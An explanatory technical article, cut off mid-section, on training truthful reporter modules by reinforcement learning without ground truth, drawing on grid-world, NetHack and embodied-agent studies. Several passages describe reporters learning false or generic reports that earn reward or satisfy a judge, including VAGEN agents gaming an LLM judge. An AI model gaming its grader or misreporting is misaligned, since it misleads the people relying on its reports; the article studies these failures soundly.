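# Training a truthful reporter with reinforcement learning when no ground-truth reporter exists

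## What is a reporter, and what is missing without a true one?

A reporter is a module that describes an agent's observations in text for a listener, a person or program that has no access to those observations and acts or answers based on the text. Engineers build such pairs when the component that reasons best works only on text. For example, a language model plans, another component moves a robot or processes an image, and the reporter passes facts from that component to the language model. One way to train a reporter is reinforcement learning, which adjusts a module's behaviour in response to numerical rewards. The reward must rise as the reports improve, but such a reward is easy to compute only for someone who already knows the facts.

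*Collaborating with language models for embodied reasoning* (Dasgupta, Kaeser-Chen et al., 2023) describes a simulated robot that moves around a room of 11 by 11 squares containing four objects and receives a picture of the squares around it. A language model called the Planner directs the robot. The task might be to pick up the circle if the blue tee (a T-shaped object) is close to the wall, and otherwise to pick up the plus. The Planner can issue commands such as "Pick up the circle", and a separate module, the Actor, turns each command into moves. But the Planner can only process text, and only the picture shows whether the tee is close to the wall. The Reporter therefore sends the Planner one of two sentences, saying either that the object is close to the wall or that it is far from it.

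The arrangement also works with larger models. In *Be My Eyes* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a small vision-language model described images to DeepSeek-R1, a text-only reasoning model whose parameters were left unchanged. The small model's replies were DeepSeek-R1's only source of information about the image. On MathVista, a test of mathematical questions about charts, diagrams and other images, DeepSeek-R1 scored 37.1% from the question text alone, the small model scored 65.1% by itself, and the two together scored 72.7%.

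### Observations, actions and rewards

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the standard setting as a loop. An agent picks an action, the environment returns an observation, and the agent updates its internal state and picks again. The agent's policy is the rule that maps its internal state to an action. A reward function assigns a number to an action in a given situation, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

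The environment's state is a complete description of its current situation, and the observations derive from it. When the observations do not reveal the whole state, the environment is partially observable. The grid room is partially observable for both the robot and the Planner. The robot's picture extends only five squares in each direction, so the tee may be outside it until the robot moves closer, and the Planner has no picture.

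Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a variable observable for a party that has immediate access to it when making a decision, and latent otherwise. The same variable can be latent for one party and observable for another, or latent for both but easier for one of them to work out. In their example, a drone streams camera and LiDAR data (distance measurements from laser pulses) to its operator. The shapes of nearby objects are latent for both, but the drone's software may estimate them far better than a person who cannot interpret a cloud of points.

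### A report is an action

Reinforcement learning can train a reporter because outputting a report is an action. *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael et al., 2016) distinguishes environment actions, which change the environment, from communication actions, which other agents observe but which do not directly affect the environment or the reward. A communication action raises the reward only if the receiver interprets it correctly and acts on it.

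Write $s$ for the state, $o$ for the reporter's observation, $m$ for the report and $a$ for the listener's action. The reporter outputs $m$ with probability $\pi_\theta(m \mid o)$, where $\theta$ stands for its trainable parameters, and the listener responds with $a$ with probability $L(a \mid m)$. One round then has the probability

$$p_\theta(s,o,m,a) = P(s)\,P(o \mid s)\,\pi_\theta(m \mid o)\,L(a \mid m).$$

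Training should raise the expected reward $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}[R]$, so it needs the gradient, the direction in which a small change of $\theta$ raises $J$ fastest. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, set out the standard derivation. The gradient of a probability equals that probability times the gradient of its logarithm, and this turns the gradient of $J$ into an average that one can estimate by running rounds and recording rewards. The logarithm also turns the product above into a sum, in which every term without $\theta$ has a gradient of zero. In their derivation the terms that vanish describe the environment. A frozen listener, one whose parameters do not change while the reporter trains, vanishes in the same way, because $L$ contains no $\theta$. What remains is the policy gradient for the reporter:

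$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[R\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m \mid o)\big].$$

Suppose the tee is close to the wall and the reporter outputs "close" with probability $p = 0.5$. Take invented average rewards of 0.9 after "close" and 0.1 after "far". If the reporter's only parameter is the log-odds of "close", the gradient of expected reward is $p(1-p)(0.9 - 0.1) = 0.2$, so training makes "close" more probable. If the Planner ignored the report, both averages would be equal and the gradient would be zero.

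The estimator does not require a derivative of the listener. Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, explain that it needs only sampled values of the reward, and that it remains valid when the sampled quantity is discrete or the reward jumps. Both conditions apply here, since words are discrete and the reward jumps when the listener picks up the circle instead of the plus. The listener can therefore be a model on somebody else's server, or a person. The estimate is noisy, however, and its variance often grows linearly with the dimension of the sampled quantity, which should make it harder to train a reporter to write a free-form paragraph than to choose between two sentences. Subtracting the average reward as a baseline generally reduces the variance substantially.

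Foerster and colleagues also tried a design in which gradients flow from receiver to sender through real-valued messages, which the system converts into discrete symbols after training. This gives the sender a richer signal, but it requires access to the listener's network internals. The agents in their experiments also started with no shared code and had to develop one together. A frozen language model can already use the English word "close", which is a large part of its appeal as a listener.

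Truth appears nowhere in the policy gradient. If the facts are to influence what the reporter learns, they have to do it through $R$.

### The ground-truth reporter

For their first experiments, Dasgupta and colleagues wrote a reporter instead of training one. Each object had a hidden property, and when the robot examined an object, a program output a sentence with the object's name and the true value of the property. A hand-written program like this, which has access to the true state of the environment and always reports it correctly, is a ground-truth reporter. Such a program is possible in a simulator because the simulator keeps a record of where everything is and uses it to draw its pictures. To check whether the tee is close to the wall, the program subtracts two coordinates. Someone still has to write the rule that turns coordinates into words, including how many squares count as close,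 but in a room this size the rule takes one line of code.

Most environments have no true reporter, as Dasgupta and colleagues point out. One household request behind their tasks was to fetch the coffee if it is still warm and a soda otherwise. The kitchen holds no record of the coffee's true temperature. A thermometer would help, but its reading can be wrong, and every other fact a listener might need would require another instrument. In a web session, a program can read a page's code exactly, but the page may confirm an order that the shop's server has rejected, and the shop controls the server's records.

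Without a ground-truth reporter, training has no source of correct example sentences and no grader. Huang and colleagues replaced the examples with the output of a stronger model, and used supervised training (imitation of examples) without reinforcement learning. They had GPT-4o answer questions about computer-generated charts and diagrams, and treated its answers as correct. GPT-4o then played both describer and reasoner in up to eight practice conversations per question, and the researchers kept a conversation that reached the same answer. Training on the resulting 12,145 examples raised accuracy on MathVista from 65.1% to 68.3% with GPT-4 as the reasoner. But if GPT-4o misread a chart the same way in its answer and in a conversation, the misreading entered the data as correct.

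### Truthful, honest, relevant, plausible

"A true report" can mean several things. Friedl and colleagues define two of them for a question about a variable $Y$. A report that $Y$ has the value $y$ is truthful if and only if

$$Y = y.$$

Only the environment matters here. The report is honest if and only if $y$ is the value that the reporter's own model of the world makes most probable, given everything it observes. In symbols, for every possible value $\hat{y}$,

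$$\Pr\nolimits_A(Y = y \mid o) \;\geq\; \Pr\nolimits_A(Y = \hat{y} \mid o),$$

where the subscript $A$ marks the reporter's model as opposed to the real environment. Honesty in this sense is the reporting of a best guess. Friedl and colleagues grant that a person who asks about $Y$ may want a probability or an expected value instead, and that the definition would then have to change.

The policy $\pi_\theta$ determines how often the reporter outputs "close", while $\Pr_A$ is the probability, in the reporter's model, that the tee *is* close. An untrained reporter might output each sentence half the time whatever the picture shows, and it is doubtful that such a network has a model of the room against which to judge its honesty. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) thought it unclear which beliefs, if any, one could ascribe to the language models of their time. They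 preferred truthfulness as a standard partly because one can check it without settling that question.

Truthfulness alone is not enough because, as Evans and colleagues note, a system that never makes a statement is trivially truthful. Dasgupta and colleagues therefore require reports to be relevant as well as true, which here means that they bear on what the listener has to decide. A plausible report is one that a reader without access to the facts would accept.

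In every row of the table below, the tee is one square from the wall, and the Planner needs information about whether the tee is close to the wall.

| Report | Probability of "close" in the reporter's model | Truthful | Honest | Relevant | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The tee is close to the wall." | 0.9 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| "The tee is blue." | 0.9 | yes | yes | no | yes |
| "The tee is far from the wall." | 0.3 | no | yes | yes | yes |
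| "The tee is far from the wall." | 0.9 | no | no | yes | yes |
| "The tee is close to the wall." | 0.3 | yes | no | yes | yes |

The report on the tee's colour is true but useless, because the task description already gives the colour. The false sentence is a sincere mistake when the model favours "far" and a dishonest report when it favours "close", but the Planner receives the same text in both cases. A dishonest report can even be true by luck, when the model favours the wrong answer and its output contradicts that answer.

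Sincere mistakes can come from a lack of information or a lack of capability, and Friedl and colleagues illustrate both with football referees. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and passes on one of their rare errors. Another has perfect linesmen but wrongly believes that someone has bribed them, and overrules a correct call. In the grid room, the first kind of mistake would happen if the picture cut off the wall, and the second if the reporter had learned to read pictures badly. More training can fix only the second kind. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in suitable environments, the honest reports of an agent with enough information and capability are exactly the truthful ones.

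Plausibility holds in every row, so it can't distinguish one row from another. A reader who judged by plausibility would even reject the correct report if they had heard that all the objects stand in the middle of the room.

### What the scorer can access

The scorer, meaning whatever computes the reward, is also subject to partial observability. Friedl and colleagues define a training strategy so that the reward may depend only on variables the developers observe. If the developers can't observe the tee's distance from the wall, the reward can't depend on it directly.

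A scorer with access to the full state can check each report against the facts. It may have that access only during training, for instance in a simulator used in place of a real kitchen.

Other scorers have access only to the observation, in this case the robot's picture, and not to the coordinates behind it. They can test how much of the picture can be reconstructed from the report, or whether the report answers questions about the picture. These tests can catch invented details, but not errors that arise because the picture itself is misleading.

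Often the scorer is given only the outcome of the task, such as whether the robot picked up the right object, as a single number for the whole episode. In the grid room, this number carries information about the wall because the simulator uses the tee's position to decide which object is right, so the reward still depends on a program that has the true state. In a kitchen, the person who receives cold coffee can supply the number even though nobody recorded a temperature.

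If several reporters observed the same scene, a scorer can compare their reports. Agreement is some evidence that the reports are true, but much weaker evidence if the reporters share a fault.

A scorer that sees just the text of a report can judge only whether it is plausible, meaning fluent, consistent and in line with general knowledge. Every report in the table would pass. A reporter trained with such a scorer may learn to output whatever the scorer would mark correct. The impossibility theorem mentioned in the title of Friedl and colleagues' paper is based on this possibility.

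The choice of reward therefore depends on which of these kinds of access the scorer has. A team that has only transcripts cannot use a reward that requires the picture, and a team with a simulator has little reason to reward reports for sounding plausible.

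## How was a reporter trained from scratch in a grid world?

Dasgupta and colleagues presented their work in 2022 at two workshops at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and won a best-paper award at one of them. Much of the four-page main text tests how well the Planner reasons when every report is correct, before turning to the trained reporter. The experiment is small enough to trace a wrong sentence to the change it causes in the network.

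### The Planner with correct reports

The Planner in the grid room was Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, in versions with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. The researchers put five worked examples in its prompt rather than training it for the room, and the model continued the pattern for a new task. The model receiving the reports therefore stayed frozen throughout. The researchers had trained the Actor in advance.

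In the first experiments, the reporter was a hand-written program. The Planner had to order an object to be examined, read the reporter's sentence and infer what to do next. The 7-billion-parameter model inferred correctly 58% of the time and the 70-billion-parameter model 96%. Guessing between two objects is right half the time, so the smaller model made little use of the facts it received, which would also give a reporter little to learn from.

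In another test, the reporter described irrelevant movements 20% of the time. When it did, the Planner had to repeat its request instead of acting.

### The network and its loss

Dasgupta and colleagues then replaced the program with a neural network. They used two tasks in which the deciding fact was visible in the robot's picture. In one, the fact was the agent's colour, and in the other it was whether a particular object was close to the wall.

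The network has three parts. Encoders turn its input into lists of numbers, a memory carries information over from earlier steps, and an output layer (the "head") gives a probability to each of two sentences that the researchers wrote in advance. The system samples one of the two sentences and sends it to the Planner. The network composes no text itself, and before training nothing connects either of its outputs with walls.

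The reward arrives at the end of the episode and depends on whether the robot picked up the right object. To turn it into changes of the network's parameters, Dasgupta and colleagues used V-trace, a standard method for systems in which many copies collect episodes in parallel. By the time an episode reaches the part of the system that learns, the policy has already changed a little, and V-trace corrects for the difference. For an episode with a single report and no discounting of later rewards, it moves the parameters in the direction

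$$\min\!\left(\bar\rho,\ \frac{\pi_\theta(m\mid o)}{\mu(m\mid o)}\right)\big(R - V(o)\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m\mid o).$$

Here $\mu$ is the older policy that produced the report $m$, and $\bar\rho$ is a cap that keeps one unusual episode from dominating. $V(o)$ is the reward the network predicts before it outputs the report, and the same loss trains this prediction to match the actual rewards. When $\mu$ equals the current policy and the cap is at least 1, the first factor is 1, which leaves the ordinary policy gradient with a baseline subtracted.

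### One wrong report

Consider again the task with the blue tee, where the right object is the circle if the tee is close to the wall and the plus otherwise. In this example, the tee is one square from the wall. The following numbers are invented. The reward is 1 for the right object and 0 for the wrong one, the predicted reward $V(o)$ is 0.5, the untrained reporter outputs each sentence half the time, and the learning rate is 1.

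The reporter outputs "far". The Planner applies the rule in the task description and gives the command "Pick up the plus". The Actor carries it out, and the episode ends with a reward of 0. This is 0.5 less than predicted, so the update makes "far" less probable for this picture and "close", the only other sentence, more probable. The log-odds of "close" rise from 0 to 0.25, and its probability rises from 0.50 to 0.56.

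Nobody told the network that the sentence was false. In other episodes, the tee is in the middle of the room, so "close" leads to the wrong object and training makes that word less likely. To do well in both kinds of episode, the network has to use the distance between the tee and the wall, which distinguishes the two in the picture.

But the Planner sometimes makes mistakes, and then the update goes in the wrong direction. The table lists all four possible episodes for the tee next to the wall.

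| Report | Object picked up | Planner followed the report | Reward | Change in log-odds of "close" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "close" | circle | yes | 1 | +0.25 |
| "close" | plus | no | 0 | −0.25 |
| "far" | plus | yes | 0 | +0.25 |
| "far" | circle | no | 1 | −0.25 |

If the Planner follows either sentence with probability $q$, the average change per episode is $0.25\,(2q-1)$. This is 0.23 when $q$ is 96% and 0.04 when $q$ is 58%, so a reporter would learn nearly six times more slowly at first with the weaker Planner. The two percentages come from the experiments with correct reports and are only a rough guide to the wall task.

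### What the researchers measured

The published result is a curve of task success during training. Dasgupta and colleagues write that the reporter learns to report truthfully, but they do not separately report how often its sentence matched the room.

In this design task success is fairly good evidence about the reports. Suppose that a share $a$ of the reports is correct and that the Actor never fails. The robot then picks up the right object with probability

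$$S = a\,q + (1-a)(1-q).$$

If the Planner follows the report 96% of the time, a success rate of 90% (again an invented figure) would require about 93% of the reports to be correct. But this calculation depends on the Planner's accuracy on these tasks, and counting the correct reports directly would have been simple, because the simulator stores the coordinates. A count could also have shown whether the reporter failed at random or whenever the tee was at the edge of the picture, since both can produce the same curve.

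The training times are harder to interpret. According to the paper, the reporter converged after 500 frames and the Actor after about 100,000, where a frame would normally be one step of the environment. An appendix equates 5,000 network updates with 140 million frames, or 28,000 frames per update. If that conversion applies here, 500 frames is less than a fiftieth of one update, which is too little for any network to learn to recognise walls. The figures may have been meant as updates, in which case the reporter needed about 14 million frames and the Actor 2.8 billion. Either way, the Actor needed about 200 times as much experience as the reporter, which is plausible because choosing between two sentences is a much smaller problem than finding and picking up objects.

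Training was still slow because the system had to query the Planner. A step in a grid world takes almost no computation, but each Planner reply requires running a language model with billions of parameters. Because the reporter had only two possible sentences, a team could store the frozen Planner's reply to each prompt and reuse it. A reporter that wrote freely would rarely produce the same prompt twice, so storing replies would save little.

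### What the network did not have to learn

The researchers supplied a lot in advance. They wrote both sentences, so the network could not get the grammar or wording wrong. Each task depended on a single open question, and both sentences answered it, so the network could not report something irrelevant, such as the colour of the tee. The Planner could already process English. With all this in place, a reward for task success favoured the true sentence.

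The network did learn, without any labelled examples, to extract one yes-or-no fact from a picture and to connect each answer with the right switch. Dasgupta and colleagues present this only as a demonstration that reinforcement learning can train parts of such a system. The result does not extend directly to free text. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows $10^{15}$ five-word strings, so a network that began by producing random strings would almost never output a sentence that helped the Planner, and would almost never receive a useful reward.

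### Selecting from sentences that are already true

Nottingham, Razeghi and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Perception*, trained a system called BLINDER to select which sentences to pass on from a long list of true ones. Dasgupta and colleagues had made that selection by hand.

BLINDER was tested in NetHack, a dungeon game with complicated rules. A program turns the state of the game into 30 to 40 sentences about the player's belongings, health and surroundings, most of them irrelevant to the current task. BLINDER starts with an empty description and adds one sentence at a time. A value model, a network with 780 million parameters, estimates how useful a description is for the task. At each step BLINDER adds the sentence that most increases this estimate, and it stops when no sentence increases it.

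The reward for a finished description $x$ is the probability that a frozen language model, given $x$ and the task $\tau$, assigns to the action $a^*$ that an expert took in the same situation:

$$R(x,\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{a^*}\big[\mathrm{LLM}(a^* \mid x, \tau)\big].$$

This method requires demonstrations but no completed episodes. For NetHack, Nottingham and colleagues used 25 demonstrations with 148 state-action pairs, which took a person less than an hour to record. Because their listener was also expensive, they collected all the rewards once, before training, from descriptions that a random policy had assembled.

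BLINDER removed 83% of the sentences on average. On new NetHack tasks, it matched or beat the full list of sentences when the listener was the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 model used in training. With GPT-3.5, which was not used in training, it beat both the full list and an automatic summary on three of five tasks. This is some evidence that the selected sentences work because of their ordinary meaning and not because of a quirk of one model.

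BLINDER can only choose from given sentences, so it cannot make the kind of mistake found in the automatic summary. Nottingham and colleagues asked a language model to summarise the facts relevant to picking up and eating an apple. It wrote "You have an apple", although the apple was still lying on the floor nearby.

The facts BLINDER selected were not always clearly relevant. In one successful episode, the player drank a potion and then crossed lava to reach a staircase. For four consecutive moves, BLINDER selected only the player's dexterity score and the number of flint stones and rocks in the inventory, and GPT-3.5 chose "move east" each time. None of these facts indicates where the stairs are. BLINDER is rewarded for selecting text that makes the expert's action likely, whether or not a person can see the connection. Nottingham and colleagues note that earlier attempts to optimise the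 input of a frozen model often produced nonsense, and they attribute some of BLINDER's better behaviour to the rule that it can only select given sentences.

They also ran BLINDER with a real robot that arranged objects on a table. A recognition model labelled the objects in a camera image, and a program derived a list of 90 sentences about their positions. If the recognition model labels an orange as an apple, every sentence about that object is false, and BLINDER can only choose sentences from the list. Its reports are therefore guaranteed to be true only if the program that writes the list has access to the true state, which it does not have on a real table.

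### Embodied agents in 2025 and 2026

Both systems are early work. By 2025, researchers could start from vision-language models, which take images as input and already write fluent descriptions, so agents no longer had to find a sensible sentence by chance. The agents built from these models differ a lot in what is trained and where the correct descriptions come from.

One option is to keep the reporter fixed and train the model that reads its reports. *VIPER* (Aissi, Grislain and colleagues, 2025) gave a small frozen vision-language model the same prompt at every step, "Describe in detail the image", and trained the language model that read the description, first by imitation of an expert and then by reinforcement learning. The system completed 75% of the test tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated household. ALFWorld also has a ground-truth reporter, a parallel text version that lists objects and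 their identifiers, including some that the picture does not show. The best agent in the comparison using this text completed 91%. The two agents also had different planners, so the gap can't be attributed to the descriptions alone.

Aissi and colleagues trace one failure to the describer. The agent picked up an apple when the goal required an egg, and the description had mentioned an apple but no egg. Training the listener can't make up for an object missing from the report, unless the listener learns to guess. They defend their choice by comparing model sizes. Replacing a describer of 220 million parameters with one of 8 billion changed the success rate by only about 2 percentage points, while using a smaller reasoning model lowered it from 72% to 57%. But neither describer received the goal or any training for the tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how much a trained reporter would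 add.

*VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) puts reporter and listener into one model. Before each action, a vision-language model of 3 billion parameters writes a description of the current state and a prediction of the next. When the reward covered only the task and the required format, the model averaged 0.76 across five kinds of task, against 0.67 for a model with free-form reasoning. As in the grid room, the description was trained on task success, with no reward for its accuracy. But the model in *VAGEN* still has the picture when it chooses an action, so a false description need not lead to a wrong move. The Planner in the grid room had only the report.

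Wang and colleagues then added a reward for accuracy, and for this they went back to the simulator. They extracted the true positions of the objects as text, and a language model acting as judge compared the agent's description with them. The additional reward at step $t$ was

$$r_t = \beta_s\, I(\hat{s}_t, s_t) + \beta_w\, I(\hat{s}_{t+1}, s_{t+1}),$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the state that the agent describes or predicts, $s$ is the true state, $I$ is a score for how well they match, and both weights were 0.5. They had first tried an automatic measure of similarity between image and text, but it was too insensitive to spatial detail. With the new reward and a more precise way of crediting individual steps, the average rose to 0.82. Some agents nevertheless learned generic descriptions that satisfied the judge without close attention to the state in front of them. This happened with a judge that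 had the true positions, so access to the facts did not by itself make the scoring reliable.

Other researchers also take correct text from the simulator. In *ERA* (2025), an algorithm reads the objects and their colours from the simulation and writes a description of the scene for use as training text. In *RoboAgent*, Xu, Zheng and Mu (2026) trained one model in several skills, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning, and used the simulator's internal information to build the supervision for each skill. Both systems are similar to the program in the grid room but more capable, and both need a simulator during training.

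Without such a program, imitation of another model is a common substitute. Kondoh and Kanezaki (2025), in *Embodied Navigation with Auxiliary Task of Action Description Prediction*, trained a navigating agent to describe its own movements. They had the agent copy a describer trained beforehand and added the copying error to the usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{RL}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}^{\mathrm{CE}}.$$

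When the agent had to find an object by its sound, its success rate rose from 31.6% to 37.4% for familiar sounds and from 24.7% to 31.4% for new ones. Learning to describe therefore helped the agent navigate, but the reward did not depend on whether the description was true. The describer's training data contained many hallways with stairs, and the agent mentioned stairs in hallways that had none. Kondoh and Kanezaki list this among the limitations of their method.

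An agent can also compare its predictions with what happens next. *What You Think is What You See* (2026) discusses agents that write down the state they infer and the state they expect, and treats the gap between the expected state and the next observation as a sign of weakness in the agent's world model. This comparison doesn't require a record of the true state, but it can only reveal errors that show up in a later observation.

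In *RM-VLM* (2026), the agent cannot access the environment's internal state. A vision-language model predicts from each image which statements about the task are true, and the paper calls these labels noisy. The system uses them to track progress through the task and to compute another policy's reward, so a false label can reward that policy for a step it has not completed.

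## When does a reward for task success make reports true?

The report that most helps a listener can be false. Whether it is true depends on how the listener responds to each sentence the reporter could output. Dasgupta and colleagues expected their reporter to converge on true and relevant reports by learning what most helps their listener, the Planner.

### Two states and two reports

In the grid-room task with the circle and the plus, the circle is the right object if the tee is close to the wall, and the plus is right if the tee is far from it. Let $a$ be the probability that a frozen listener picks the circle after reading "close", and $b$ the probability that it picks the plus after reading "far". The reward is 1 or 0 as before, so the expected reward for a report is the probability that the listener picks the right object after reading it.

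| Position of the tee | Expected reward for "close" | Expected reward for "far" | Advantage of the true report |
|---|---|---|---|
| close | $a$ | $1-b$ | $a+b-1$ |
| far | $1-a$ | $b$ | $a+b-1$ |

The true report therefore earns more, in both states, exactly when

$$a + b > 1.$$

If the sum is exactly 1, the listener behaves the same way after both sentences and the reporter has nothing to learn. If it is less than 1, the listener responds to each sentence at least slightly as if it meant the opposite, and training favours the false report in both states.

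The listener does not have to be good at the task. Suppose it is biased towards the plus, with $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.9$. When the tee is close to the wall, the listener picks the circle 30% of the time after a true report and 10% of the time after a false one, so the true report still has an advantage of 0.2. A listener with $a = 0.95$ and $b = 0.04$ picks the circle almost regardless of what it reads. Here $a + b = 0.99$, just under 1, so the reward very slightly favours false reports.

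If the tee is close with probability $p$ given the reporter's picture, reporting "close" earns $(2p-1)(a+b-1)$ more than reporting "far". When $a+b>1$, the best policy is to report the more probable state, which Friedl and colleagues define as the honest report.

The size of the advantage determines how quickly a reporter can learn. If the two Planners made symmetric errors, so that $a = b$, the smaller model's accuracy of 58% gave an advantage of $0.58 + 0.58 - 1 = 0.16$, and the larger model's 96% gave 0.92. Suppose someone wanted to find out by trial which sentence earns more when the tee is close. Writing $\Delta$ for the advantage, the usual formula for comparing two success rates (with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference) gives

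$$n \approx 3.9\,\frac{1-\Delta^2}{\Delta^2}$$

trials of each sentence. This is about 150 for the smaller model. For the larger model the formula gives less than one trial, which shows that the approximation has broken down, but an exact test needs only five. Reinforcement learning doesn't run a test of this kind, but it has to learn from the same noisy rewards.

### More than two reports

The condition fails once the reporter has a third sentence to choose from. Suppose a mug of coffee can be hot, lukewarm or cold, and the listener should serve it if it is hot and reheat it otherwise. The frozen listener reheats the coffee 5% of the time after reading "hot", 40% after "lukewarm" and 95% after "cold". These numbers are invented, but the behaviour is not absurd, since some people drink lukewarm coffee.

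When the mug is lukewarm, the true report earns 0.40 on average and the false report "cold" earns 0.95, so training favours "cold". If the three temperatures are equally common, a reporter that is always truthful succeeds 77% of the time, while one that calls lukewarm mugs cold succeeds 95% of the time, with a third of its reports false. A plot of task success would correctly show an improvement at the task, even though the reports had become less truthful.

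For a state $s$, let $x_s$ be the right action and $m_s$ the true report, and let $L(x \mid m)$ be the probability that the listener takes action $x$ after reading $m$. The reward favours true reports if, in every state $s$,

$$L(x_s \mid m_s) > L(x_s \mid m) \quad \text{for every other available report } m.$$

In words, the true report must be the one most likely to produce the right action. With two states, two reports and two actions, these inequalities reduce to $a+b>1$. With more reports they are separate conditions, and if any one fails, some false report earns at least as much reward on average as the true one. If outcomes can be better or worse instead of just right or wrong, expected reward replaces the probability of the right action.

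A reporter that writes free text can produce a very large number of other reports, such as "The mug is ice cold". It can also write "Reheat the mug now", which is an instruction rather than a report. No one can check the condition for every possible string, so a team that trains such a reporter on task success has to look at what it writes.

### What the task leaves out

Details that don't affect the task get no training signal. Suppose the reporter also mentions the mug's colour, and the listener reheats green and red mugs equally often. Both colour words then get the same reward on average, so a reporter that starts out naming random colours will keep doing so. A pre-trained reporter may keep its initial accuracy or lose it as a side effect of other updates. Wrong colours do no harm until somebody uses the reports for another purpose, such as finding out whose mug is in the microwave.

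The reporter may also not learn to distinguish states that call for the same action. Lukewarm and cold mugs both need reheating, so a reporter loses no reward by describing them the same way. That shared description can be true but vague if the available sentences include "The mug is not hot", but some reports will be false if the only options are "hot", "lukewarm" and "cold".

All of this assumes that the reporter is rewarded for the outcome the listener is trying to achieve. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed a better-informed sender and a receiver whose interests differ. In equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone, the sender in effect reports only which interval the fact lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found errors in the proof and published a correct one in a corrigendum, but the theorem stands.

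For example, suppose a mug needs between 0 and 1 minute of heating, with all times equally likely. The listener wants to heat it for exactly the time needed, but the reporter is rewarded most when the listener heats it for 0.1 minutes longer. Each loses the square of the difference between the actual heating time and the time they prefer. If the listener trusted exact figures, the reporter would do best to add 0.1 to each, so honest reporting of exact figures is not an equilibrium.

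A coarse split is stable. Suppose the reporter outputs "short" for times under 0.3 minutes and "long" for the rest. The listener's best responses are the midpoints of the two intervals, 0.15 and 0.65 minutes. For a mug that needs exactly 0.3 minutes, the reporter's reward is highest when the listener responds with 0.4, which is halfway between the two midpoints, so both words give the same reward. For any shorter time "short" gives more reward, and for any longer time "long" does. With this much conflict, no split into three intervals is stable.

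Crawford and Sobel show that, under further assumptions, the most informative equilibrium becomes more useful to the receiver as the two sides' preferences become more similar. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* gives the two extremes. There is an equilibrium in which the sender reveals everything if the two sides have common interests, but if their interests are exactly opposed, no equilibrium gives either side a better result than "babbling", in which the reports carry no information.

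These results assume a listener that adjusts to the sender's strategy. If the listener is frozen and takes reports at face value, a reporter with the conflicting reward can add 0.1 minutes every time without losing credibility. An online shop would create this kind of conflict if it rewarded the model that writes its product descriptions for sales, since a sale is not always what the customer needs.

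### When the listener learns too

Training the listener together with the reporter does not necessarily solve the problem with the mug. The listener could learn to reheat the coffee after "lukewarm", but it could also learn to reheat it after "hot". In 1969, the philosopher David Lewis described situations like this, now called signalling games. A sender observes a state and sends a signal, and a receiver who cannot observe the state chooses an action. Both receive the same reward, and the signals have no meaning at the start.

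With $n$ states, $n$ signals and a different right action for each state, any one-to-one assignment of signals to states works perfectly if the receiver decodes it the same way. There are $n!$ such codes, which is 6 for three states and 3,628,800 for ten. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) shows the two codes for two states, one of which reverses the other. For any number of states, only one code agrees with English, but all of them earn the same reward. This is also true when the listener is a second network trained to rebuild the original state from the text.

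The quantity $a+b-1$ also helps to explain how a pair ends up with one code or another. Call it $x$, and let $y$ be the corresponding quantity for the reporter: the probability that it outputs "close" when the tee is close, plus the probability that it outputs "far" when the tee is far, minus 1. If the two positions are equally common, the success rate is

$$S = \frac{1 + xy}{2}.$$

Success is perfect when $x = y = 1$, and also when $x = y = -1$, where every report is false and the listener does the opposite of what it reads. The reporter gains by increasing $y$ when $x$ is positive and by decreasing it when $x$ is negative. The listener's incentive to change $x$ depends on the sign of $y$ in the same way. When $x$ and $y$ start near zero and the reporter and listener learn at the same speed, they usually move towards true reports if $x + y$ is positive at the start and towards false ones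 if it is negative. A frozen listener that understands English keeps $x$ positive throughout.

In random networks, the starting values are set by chance. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* describes a simple learning process in which the sender has an urn for each state, containing one ball for each signal. The sender draws a ball to choose the signal and adds another ball of the same kind after a success. If "far" happens to succeed the first time the tee is close, its probability in that state rises from 1/2 to 2/3, so early chance successes can determine which signal the sender ends up using for each state.

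At $x = y = 0$, neither side can gain by changing alone. The reporter's output is unrelated to the room, the listener ignores it, and the pair succeeds half the time. Game theorists call an equilibrium "pooling" when the sender uses the same signal in every state. Such equilibria are more attractive when one state is common. If the tee is close to the wall in 90% of the episodes, a listener that always picks the circle succeeds 90% of the time without reading anything.

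Convergence in training does not show which equilibrium a pair has reached. *On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) counted a run on a game with several pure equilibria as successful if it approached any of them, and some of the games tested had only pooling equilibria. For a reporter, most of these outcomes would be useless or misleading.

Two agents that take turns as sender and receiver can earn the full reward without a common code. In *Successful Misunderstandings*, Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues (2025) let agents develop signals in an environment where the sender could not observe the receiver's action. The agents always learned to earn the full reward, but in some runs the receiver responded to a signal with a different action from the one the sender would have chosen on receiving it. These pairs worked well together until a new partner joined, and then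 they failed to communicate successfully with it.

### Language drift

Engineers today would normally start both sides with fluent English, which should strongly favor true reports. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) tested whether this is enough. The sender translated French image captions into English, and the receiver translated the English into German. Both had first learned to translate from human translations. The researchers then trained the sender by reinforcement learning, rewarding it based on the probability the receiver gave to the correct German sentence, and trained the receiver at the same time.

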